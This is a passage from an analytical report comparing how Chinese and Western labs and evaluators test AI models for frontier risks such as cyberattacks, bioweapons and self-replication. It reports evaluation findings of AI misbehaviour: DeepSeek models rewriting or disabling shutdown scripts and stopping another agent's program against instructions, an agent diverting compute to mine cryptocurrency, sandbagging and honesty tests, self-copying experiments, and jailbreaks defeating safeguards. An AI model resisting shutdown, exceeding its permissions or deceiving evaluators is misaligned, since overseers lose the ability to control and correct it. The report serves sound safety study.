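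There is some evidence of private testing. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported, from an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks, particularly their ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek didn't publish the results. If the report is right, the company had already tested for two of the dangers that most worry American labs without saying so in its model reports. But a single anonymous source is weak evidence, and the report doesn't show how hard the tests were.

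In 2026 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, co-authored a paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". This is better evidence of what DeepSeek believes than an anonymous report, because Liang runs the company. But an outsider can't tell from that word how often a particular DeepSeek model misbehaves, or how much misbehaviour the company would accept before holding a model back.

### Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot

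Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a public benchmark that measures whether an AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai presented the score as a measure of the model's capability and did not discuss whether an attacker could use the same ability. Anthropic, by contrast, ran the benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 as part of its assessment of cyber risk.

So a Chinese lab can publish evidence about a danger without publishing its judgment of that danger. An American reader can use the score to estimate GLM-5's cyber risk, but the estimate would be the reader's own. If Z.ai considered the danger, its reasoning is unknown.

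Z.ai, the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, said it had not commissioned outside testing of GLM-5 before release. According to the institute's index, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations, but the company gave no details of what those evaluations covered or found. The institute credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, systems for responding to incidents, and measures against threats from models in internal use.

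GLM-5 is also several versions old. Willison (2026), a blog by a software developer who follows Chinese models, reports that GLM-5.4 is Z.ai's first "loop transformer". An ordinary model runs each layer once for every word or part of a word it writes, while GLM-5.4 runs a group of layers several times and refines the result on each pass, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. This may affect safety, because the extra work doesn't appear in any written reasoning that a monitor could read. Either way, tests of GLM-5 are weaker evidence about GLM-5.4 because its design is new.

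The institute found no published results for Qwen 3.5 Max on any of the dangers in the table, but its reviewers praised Alibaba for being more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They mentioned an incident in which an agent acted without permission, and judged that Alibaba had handled it properly. The incident was probably the one involving ROME, the agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

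If so, Alibaba's most useful contribution came from an accident rather than a planned evaluation. ROME started mining cryptocurrency without a test prompting it to, so the finding didn't depend on a Western list of dangers. This makes it more independent than most of what Chinese labs have published about safety, and American labs could use it to check their own agents for the same behaviour. But accidents reveal only dangers that occur and that somebody notices, so they can't replace testing whether a model will help with biological weapons, where even one failure could be disastrous.

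Moonshot isn't in the index, but its 2025 report on Kimi K2 has a section on red-teaming. The company used Promptfoo, an American open-source tool that writes hostile prompts and checks the answers, to compare K2 with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The prompts covered harmful content, privacy and security, and some asked about chemical and biological weapons. As with R1, the test measured how well the model resisted such requests, not how much it would help someone who got past its refusals.

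### The July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents and survey answers, and seven independent experts then graded the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

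| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, but Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, in the overall grades. xAI and Mistral both failed overall.

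The two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, also did better on current harms than on risk assessment. The current harms category includes scores on outsiders' safety benchmarks, privacy and real incidents, so a company's grade depends less on which safety tests it chooses to publish. On risk assessment, reviewers have almost nothing to grade if a company publishes nothing. Both companies beat Meta on current harms, although Meta publishes far more about its tests.

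This is a reason not to judge a company's models by its silence, but it doesn't show that Chinese labs' models are safe from severe misuse. A model can score well on a benchmark of everyday harms and still be dangerous in the hands of a skilled attacker.

The grading scale blurs the distinction between poor transparency and poor practice. It defines an F in risk assessment as "no credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", which is a claim about what a company does, but the evidence on the Chinese companies is mostly a lack of published documents. The institute concedes that it struggles to tell the two problems apart, because companies control what they disclose. An F is a fair grade for the public record, but it doesn't establish that DeepSeek or Alibaba ran no tests.

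Another possible objection is that the criteria come largely from Western and international practice. The institute compares companies' practices with the European Union's code of practice for AI and with laws in California, New York and Illinois. Some indicators give credit for signing the European code or reporting to the G7, which a Chinese company has little reason to do. The institute tried to compensate by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each area. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is a professor in Beijing.

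The objection matters more for the overall grades than for risk assessment. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a sensible question in any country, and it now appears in China's own official documents. Different institutions could more plausibly explain a low grade for not signing a European code than silence about pathogens.

In their recommendations to the Chinese companies, the reviewers said that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. This is the clearest accusation of deference in the published evidence, though it concerns deference to Beijing rather than to American labs. No binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risk, so a company that waited for one would have no rule to follow.

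The accusation may be too sweeping. The institute makes the same recommendation to Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, although it also credits Z.ai with some safety research of its own. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the survey, so reviewers had to infer their strategies from the companies' publications.

### Who does the testing

By October 2026 ByteDance had a department for alignment and preparedness. OpenAI uses "preparedness" for its own work on severe risks, so the name suggests that ByteDance had the organisation of American labs in mind and was interested in frontier risk beyond the tests required for filing. But the department's existence is only weak evidence of what it tests, and ByteDance is one of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count.

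Other companies probably have far fewer people for this work. One estimate by practitioners is five to ten safety staff per Chinese AI company, but this could be misleading if other teams at a company moderate content or prepare its filings. Alibaba, for example, divides the work between the Qwen team and the group's security team.

If the estimate is roughly right, small safety teams would make Chinese labs' judgments both less thorough and more closely correlated with American ones. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5's biological abilities included 350 questions on virology, 108 on laboratory protocols and several design tasks, and OpenAI compared some of the results with those of panels of scientists. Ten people who also had to prepare a model for filing could hardly write their own version of these tests. They would more likely use public tests, and many of the best-known ones come from the United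 States.

A larger department could spare people to write new tests. The independence of ByteDance's judgments will depend more on whether its department writes them than on the department's size, because a hundred people running American benchmarks would still miss the problems those benchmarks miss.

### Why the labs say so little

One explanation for the silence is that Chinese companies do little testing for frontier risk. The estimate of staff numbers supports this, as does Z.ai's answer that it commissioned no outside tests. The French company Mistral provides indirect support, because it had published no more about dangerous capabilities than DeepSeek had, and it doesn't answer to the Communist Party. A developer in any country may give safety testing low priority if it is short of money and trying to catch up with richer rivals.

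The other explanation is that companies test their models but keep the results private. They certainly do this with the safety tests required for filing, which don't have to cover frontier risk, so many of the 813 releases without a disclosure probably went through some testing. The evidence for private tests of frontier risk is weaker. It consists mainly of the report about DeepSeek and Z.ai's evaluations of GLM-5, which may not have covered frontier risk at all.

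Companies have reasons to keep bad results private. A finding that a model helps with cyberattacks could worry customers, attract the regulator's attention and give American politicians an argument for more restrictions. For an open-weight model, it could also show attackers what to try on copies that the company can't recall. State-linked bodies also limit what they publish. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in 2025 but anonymized most of the results.

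Companies usually want to advertise good results, so if Chinese labs were testing widely for frontier risk and finding little, they would probably publish more than they do. Secrecy therefore doesn't fully explain why they publish so little, which suggests that they either test little or don't like what they find. A lab might also publish little because it sees no benefit in raising the subject, which may be common where customers don't ask about pathogens and officials are more interested in growth.

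The law also matters. The American state laws the institute cites, some of which had yet to take effect in June, require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. China has no equivalent. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as high-risk capabilities, but the only high-risk capability it requires companies to evaluate is help with cyberattacks. American companies published safety reports before any of these laws, so the laws can't fully explain the difference. But DeepSeek's experience with *Nature* suggests that a Chinese lab will explain more when somebody with authority asks.

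Chinese labs probably run more safety tests than they publish, mostly for harmful content. They probably run far fewer tests for frontier risk than the leading American labs do, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to produce. A company could show dated test records to an auditor both governments trust, without publishing them. The auditor would need to see what the company tested, whether it removed the model's refusals before testing, and whether the results changed anything before release. Former staff could describe the same things, and job advertisements would show whether a company was hiring biologists and security specialists or only content reviewers.

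Participation in the academy's 2026 evaluations is another clue to whether companies have good unpublished results on frontier risk. Companies register voluntarily, and the academy planned to test their models in June and July, issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that had already tested a model privately and found little wrong would have little to lose by registering. If few registered, or if they registered only for tests of everyday harms, it would be harder to believe that they had such results.

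The easiest way to find out whether a lab has tested its models privately would be to ask for results on its old ones. Commercial secrecy matters much less once a company has replaced a model, so a lab with private records could publish its results for a retired version within days, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. A lab that never ran the tests would have to run them first.

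## Whether Chinese and Western evaluators reach the same findings

Chinese labs publish too little to compare their judgments directly with American ones. Research institutes, safety organisations and government bodies publish more, and evaluators in China and the West have tested some of the same models. These tests come closest to an experiment on independence, because the model stays roughly the same while the evaluator changes.

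If a Chinese and an American group test a model on the same forty hacking puzzles and get the same score, they have mainly confirmed that neither made a mistake in running the puzzles, not that the puzzles measure danger. Agreement is much better evidence when the two groups built their tests separately.

Disagreement can mislead too, since two groups may define a danger differently or test different versions of a model. Even one evaluator's results vary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In July 2026, its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* reported that the model scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well an AI can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In a joint assessment by CAISI and the UK later that month, the model scored 24 per cent on the same test. A gap of two or three points between a Chinese and an American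 result would therefore be little evidence of a real disagreement.

There are also too few cases to measure how closely the evaluators' errors are related. If two evaluators each miss one dangerous model in ten and their errors are independent, they would have to test about a hundred dangerous models before we could expect one that both miss. Both sides have published tests of only a handful of models, and nobody knows yet which verdicts were wrong. We can still compare which dangers the evaluators look for, where their tests come from and whether their verdicts agree.

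### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The laboratory's July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers 18 models from seven developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. No model crossed a red line, the laboratory's limit for intolerable risk, but some were in the yellow zone, where it recommends stronger safeguards.

| Danger | Verdict on the 18 models |
|---|---|
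| Cyberattacks | None crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | None crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

The laboratory tested for deception partly with MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In MASK, a model first answers a neutral question, to establish what it believes. It is then pressured to say something else, and its new answer counts as honest if it matches the first. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest honesty score, 93.5 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3 the lowest, 45.2 per cent. The laboratory tested some models both with and without written reasoning. If those results are counted separately, the ten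 Chinese results average 52 per cent and the ten American ones 65 per cent.

The Shanghai laboratory has government backing, so these results are some evidence that it doesn't bias its findings towards Chinese models. The results also don't divide neatly by country, since GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored lower than most of the Qwen models.

Another test measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in an evaluation to hide an ability. The researchers told each model to answer a set percentage of 200 general-knowledge questions correctly, then measured how far it missed the target. They took two measures from OpenAI's published evaluation code and added one of their own. For targets below a model's normal score, DeepSeek-V3 missed by an average of 11 percentage points, Gemini by 13, and Alibaba's QwQ-32b by 56. But the test measures how well a model can underperform when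 told to. A model could do this well and never do it unprompted, so an American evaluator could accept every number and still not call the result scheming.

The laboratory published version 1.5 in February 2026, covering 13 newer models. Most were Chinese, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, and the American ones included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its summary table no longer assigns each danger to a zone, which makes the verdicts harder to compare with the earlier ones.

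The researchers tested the models' hacking ability with an American benchmark, CyBench, and one developed at their own laboratory, PACEbench. CyBench is a set of puzzles in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The models solved easy and moderate puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from their own mistakes. PACEbench tests attacks on simulated computer systems. The researchers added 17 complex scenarios to it, for a total of 32 environments.

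Version 1.5 also shows how quickly Western research reaches Chinese evaluators. The laboratory justified the update partly with METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. It also added an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. Western researchers had described the effect a year earlier, but the laboratory contributed new evidence that contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the training data was enough to cause dishonesty in other areas.

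### Evaluators in Beijing

Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework, launched a platform in 2025 to monitor frontier risks in models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. The platform scores each model on dangerous abilities and on safety, then combines the two scores into a risk index. A model with detailed knowledge of pathogens that reliably refuses to share it can therefore have a lower risk index than a less knowledgeable model that answers any question.

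The first report found that the highest index recorded had risen over the previous year for every danger it covered:

| Danger | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

The GPT and Claude models had consistently low indices. The DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then improved on the three kinds of misuse.

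By May 2026, according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. After Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform that July, the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is consistent with the Shanghai laboratory's finding that no model had crossed a red line, because the models were a year newer and a threshold on an index of test scores is different from a limit on intolerable outcomes.

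The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology contributes less to the comparison than its position suggests, because it anonymised most results of its July 2025 tests of 15 Chinese models. Outsiders therefore can't match a particular DeepSeek model's result to a Western result.

In November 2026 Concordia published its most detailed assessment of a single model, the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no say in the tests or the conclusions. Concordia compared the model with its April version, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

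V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested. In cybersecurity, it could help a user find and exploit flaws but couldn't on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target. It beat human baselines on some biological tests, and Concordia thought it might help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It was worse at covert manipulation than the April version because its attempts were easier to spot.

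Its safeguards were weaker than this suggests. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia attacked it with jailbreaks that adapted to its answers. Extra filters around the model, called external guardrails, recovered 18 to 47 points. As with DeepSeek's R1, the results without these filters matter more, because downloaded copies lack them.

The model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods. However, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them.

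Fangcun AI, another Beijing organisation, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, found something very similar in V4.1 Flash, a smaller DeepSeek model released on 17 October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes Fangcun's 34 evaluations. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. The figure fell to 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

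The drop from 39 to 2 per cent suggests that the model mostly wasn't putting its survival above everything else. Fangcun's explanation was that the model's "drive to finish the job" could override caution. That is still dangerous, since a real operator might forget to include the instruction. Explicit instructions also didn't always work. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere with it.

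Fangcun received no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. A company that pays for a test may choose a tester it expects to be lenient, so it is reassuring that an unpaid group found a similar weakness. But the near match between 39 and 40 per cent is partly luck, because the groups tested different models under different conditions. The similarity may also have a common cause. Concordia's listed benchmarks include Shutdown-Resistance, and the best-known test of that kind comes from Palisade Research, an American group. Fangcun's blackmail scenarios resemble an Anthropic test. Both Chinese groups also warned that the models often seemed to recognise they were being tested, so both results could be wrong for the same reason.

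### American and British evaluators

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers. In hacking ability, the model was probably the best open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. It was well behind the strongest closed American models:

| Model | ExploitBench | Hard hacking puzzles from CTF-Archive |
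|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GLM-5.2 refused most requests that were openly malicious. But CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, with no reason stated, and it refused none of them. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it was working as an agent, though it was less resistant than American models to attacks that CAISI's software had tailored to it.

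CAISI's results also show why the source of a test matters. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The tests measure different skills, so the larger gap on PortBench may partly reflect a real difference in ability. But a model can also do well on a public test because the questions, or similar ones, were in its training data.

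The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) and CAISI (2026) covered only cyberattacks. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated break-in to a company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so the evaluators concluded only that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems if somebody first gave it access.

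Several other Western groups have tested DeepSeek V4. CAISI put China's best models roughly eight months behind America's in overall ability. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that one fixed piece of text could get past V4 Pro's safeguards on many questions, so an attacker wouldn't need much skill. UK AISI compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and found that the gap had narrowed during 2026, as Clark reported in *Import AI 465* (2026).

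American evaluators don't always publish promptly either. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department officials couldn't decide what to do with them. An outsider might have concluded during that time that CAISI hadn't tested R1, just as outsiders now wonder whether Chinese labs have tested their models.

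### Paired verdicts

The table below compares the findings for models that both groups have assessed. For V4 Pro, the Chinese findings are for the August version and the Western ones for earlier versions.

| Model and danger | Chinese finding | Western finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528: cyberattacks | Below the yellow line (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*) | DeepSeek's models trail the best American ones (CAISI, September 2025) |
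| DeepSeek V4 Pro: cyberattacks | Helps attackers but can't complete a live attack alone (Concordia AI) | Solves about 32% of hard hacking puzzles, against 70.5% for GPT-5.5 (CAISI) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro: resistance to jailbreaks | Safety scores fall by 40 to 65 points (Concordia AI) | Safeguards are brittle (*Security Stress Test*) |
| GPT and Claude models: harmful biological requests | Consistently low risk (Concordia's monitoring platform) | Refuse more often than Chinese models (CAISI) |

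No row contains a clear contradiction. The two sides also rank models similarly. CAISI put GLM-5.2 ahead of V4 Pro on hacking puzzles, and Concordia found that the later V4 Pro was still behind the best open-weight model it tested.

The value of this agreement depends on which tests the evaluators used. Chinese evaluators used many Western tests, but the Western evaluations described here used no Chinese tests.

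| Test or tool | What it does | Origin | Evaluators who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs AI agents through tasks | UK government | Chinese and Western |
| CyBench | Sets hacking puzzles | United States | Chinese and Western |
| MASK | Tests honesty under pressure | United States | Chinese |
| Agentic-Misalignment | Threatens a model's goals or operation | Anthropic | Chinese |
| SciKnowEval | Includes harmful science questions | China | Chinese |
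| PACEbench | Simulates attacks on computer systems | China | Chinese |
| ExploitBench | Tests whether a model can exploit software flaws | United States | Western |
| HijackEval | Tries to hijack an agent | CAISI, private | Western |

The Shanghai laboratory's tests of general agentic ability and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 both used the same ready-made agent that comes with Inspect. If that agent handles long tasks badly, both groups will underestimate what a model could do with a better agent.

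The agreement about V4 Pro's safeguards is stronger evidence because Concordia and FAR.AI bypassed them with different methods. Concordia used attacks that adapted to the model, while FAR.AI reused a fixed text. The agreement that American models refuse more biological requests is also stronger evidence, because CAISI wrote its own questions and kept them private. Chinese and Western evaluators also agree about biological ability. On Concordia's platform, four models beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting. The most likely explanation for the agreement in these cases is that both sides are right.

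Both evaluations also fail to measure how much help a determined user could get from the downloaded weights. CAISI didn't test any model after removing its trained refusals, and Concordia tested V4 Pro only through an online interface. Agreement between their findings therefore isn't evidence about that worst case.

Chinese evaluators add the most when they test for risks that Western governments have examined least. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 and the joint report on Kimi K3 include no tests of shutdown, self-replication or covert action. Concordia and Fangcun tested DeepSeek's models for these and found weaknesses. Even if they borrowed some scenarios from American researchers, the results are new, and an American lab could use them to decide what to check in its own agents.

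### The self-replication dispute

The sharpest disagreement began between two groups in Shanghai. In December 2024, one of them, at Fudan University, announced that two models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, had crossed a red line by copying themselves without human help. The Llama system succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and the Qwen system in 90 per cent. The researchers contrasted these results with those of OpenAI and Google, which had reported the lowest risk level for much more capable models.

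Seven months later, the Shanghai laboratory tested 18 models for self-replication, including the two that the Fudan group had tested. It reported that none had crossed a red line and that only some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Neither of the two models Fudan tested is a reasoning model, so the laboratory's summary implies that both were in the green zone, the least serious category, whereas the Fudan group had put them in the most serious.

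Different definitions explain much of this. The Fudan researchers counted a trial as a success if the AI system produced a working, separate copy of itself with no human intervention, even if the copy ran on the same machine. They gave the models software for using a computer and the goal of replicating. The Shanghai laboratory required an agent to install a complete working replica, including the model's weights and everything needed to run it, on other machines without supervision.

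Copying files on a machine that already holds them is much easier than reaching a new machine and getting everything to run there, so the results of both experiments could be true of the same models.

The two groups also drew their red lines in different places. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Under a literal reading, a copy on the same machine crosses this line, so Fudan's claim holds. In the Shanghai framework, a red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a model that copies itself on a researcher's computer hasn't caused one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that developers' published thresholds also differ, so much that outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one.

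The Fudan team extended its work in March 2025 and reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. A month later UK AISI released RepliBench, which divides self-replication into stages: obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The five models the institute tested completed many of the tasks but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. The institute concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves in the real world.

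A model can do well on Fudan's test and badly on a test of the whole process. Suppose a model succeeds at copying itself 90 per cent of the time but completes each of three other stages only half the time. If the stages are independent, it will complete all four in about 11 per cent of attempts (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

Later evaluators have mostly kept the broader definition. UK AISI says its simplified tests measure whether an AI can replicate "across compute", meaning from one set of machines to another. The Shanghai laboratory's February 2026 report added a scenario in which an agent faces persistent threats of termination. Concordia's finding that V4 Pro has only a limited ability to replicate itself also fits the more cautious view, though V4 Pro is a much stronger model than the two that Fudan tested.

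Fudan's narrow finding seems sound and useful. It showed that fairly weak models could already make a local copy of themselves, which is one part of the self-replication that many researchers had treated as distant. The announcement overstated the danger because the experiment left out the stages that would make a rogue copy hard to stop. The British institute and the Shanghai laboratory both required more than a local copy, so their lower estimates aren't failed attempts to reproduce Fudan's result. To settle the remaining questions, one group would have to run the same models through both kinds of test.

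The dispute is also evidence about independence, because the Fudan team said it had followed OpenAI's and Google's methods, yet it reached and published the opposite conclusion. The two Shanghai groups also differed more from each other than the laboratory differed from UK AISI, so there was no single Chinese view of this danger.

### What evaluators can tell us about companies

Chinese evaluators have shown that they can judge frontier risk competently and will publish bad results about Chinese models. They run their own experiments and sometimes test for dangers that Western governments leave out, so they aren't just repeating Western verdicts. They depend on the West mainly for their choice of tests. CyBench, MASK and the shutdown scenarios could mislead careful evaluators in China as easily as in the United States.

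Concordia's staff also have professional contact with Western evaluators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia as a contributor, along with researchers from Western organisations such as Apollo Research. The European Union's AI Office invited Concordia to a workshop on what the Office should require of outside evaluators. These contacts probably make Concordia better at its work, but they also make it more likely to share Western researchers' assumptions. Western evaluators have even closer ties with one another, because the United States, Britain and eight other governments share their evaluation methods in a group that doesn't include China.

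DeepSeek or Alibaba might judge risk quite differently from the evaluators. An evaluator gains attention when it finds a danger, while a company that finds one may lose customers or have to delay a product. Evaluators also don't have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

The likely direction of the difference isn't obvious. Concordia is probably closer to Western safety researchers than a typical company team is, so its results may overstate both how much Chinese labs' judgments overlap with American ones and how carefully the labs look for risks.

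Companies could narrow the gap by using outside evaluators before release, and some have started to. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent worked with two safety firms, Fangcun and Alice, to test its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. DeepSeek's commission to Concordia is also a good sign, because DeepSeek gave up the right to change or block the findings. But Concordia's report came out more than three months after the date in the model's name, too late to affect the decision to release it.

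No Chinese government body clearly fills the gap. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, didn't appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. So unless a company hires an outside evaluator, its judgment of a model's risks before release may depend on a few employees and what they have learned to worry about.

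## Staff, beliefs and learning from American labs

People who judge a model's risk learn what to worry about from teachers, colleagues and reading. The best evidence of where Chinese lab staff trained comes from DeepSeek, because its papers list hundreds of contributors. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the contributors to DeepSeek's first five papers. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published an update in June 2026 that added two papers.

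| | First five papers | All seven papers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Always at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 authors with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States.

Even these figures may overstate the American connection. They come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications that can confuse researchers who share a name. The first study listed DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and a company called Health First, and it included Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among people who had moved repeatedly between China and the United States. Some of these records probably belong to other people with the same names.

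Researchers who have worked in America may still have disproportionate influence. They are the most-cited group among DeepSeek's authors. Thirty-one people contributed to all seven papers, and only ten of them are known to have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

Neither study covers Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, and neither identifies who at DeepSeek judges safety. The contributor lists also include data annotators and business and compliance staff.

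A researcher who did a doctorate in California may have former classmates at OpenAI or Anthropic, and may hear about a worrying result before it is published. Most DeepSeek authors probably have few such ties, so they depend more on what American labs choose to publish. Private influence is therefore less likely, but researchers at DeepSeek and at American labs can still learn about AI risk from the same documents.

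### What Chinese readers see of the Western debate

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays, all of which predict AI far more capable than humans within a few years. Two of the essays, *AI 2027* and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, probably reached more than a million Chinese readers each. About 85 per cent of the sources described the essays neutrally.

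The coverage left out much of the politics. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it. One financial news provider translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Individual writers and editors most likely chose what to omit, since the originals are freely available in China.

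As a result, Chinese readers received the Western argument about dangerous AI largely intact. If a danger is missing from that argument, they may overlook it too. We can't tell from view counts how many of these readers work at frontier labs, but researchers who follow AI news closely very likely came across the essays.

### Surveys of researchers

No good survey compares the staff of Chinese and American frontier labs. The nearest substitute is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published AI research. It groups respondents by where they took their first degree, using the category Asia rather than China. Respondents answered one question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another about how likely AI was to cause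 human extinction. The table gives the median probabilities.

| Outcome | Educated in Asia | Educated in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
| Human extinction (separate question) | 10% | 5% |

Researchers educated in Asia were more hopeful overall, yet they gave extinction twice the probability, 10 per cent against 5. They also rated extinction as more likely than an extremely bad outcome, which makes little sense because extinction is itself an extremely bad outcome. The wording of the questions evidently affects the answers a lot, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence that their beliefs differ. At most, the survey is evidence against the idea that researchers educated in Asia see no severe danger.

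Results also differ when the questions are open. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* let researchers describe their worries in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as the greatest. A person can think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation this year.

Other surveys either include too few people from Asia or from frontier labs, or question students rather than lab staff. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts on AI risk, of whom only 17 reported being from Asia and nine worked at a frontier AI company. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, where Chinese labs are likely to recruit. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, but someone who expects mostly good results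 can still think a disaster fairly likely, as the Asian column of the table shows.

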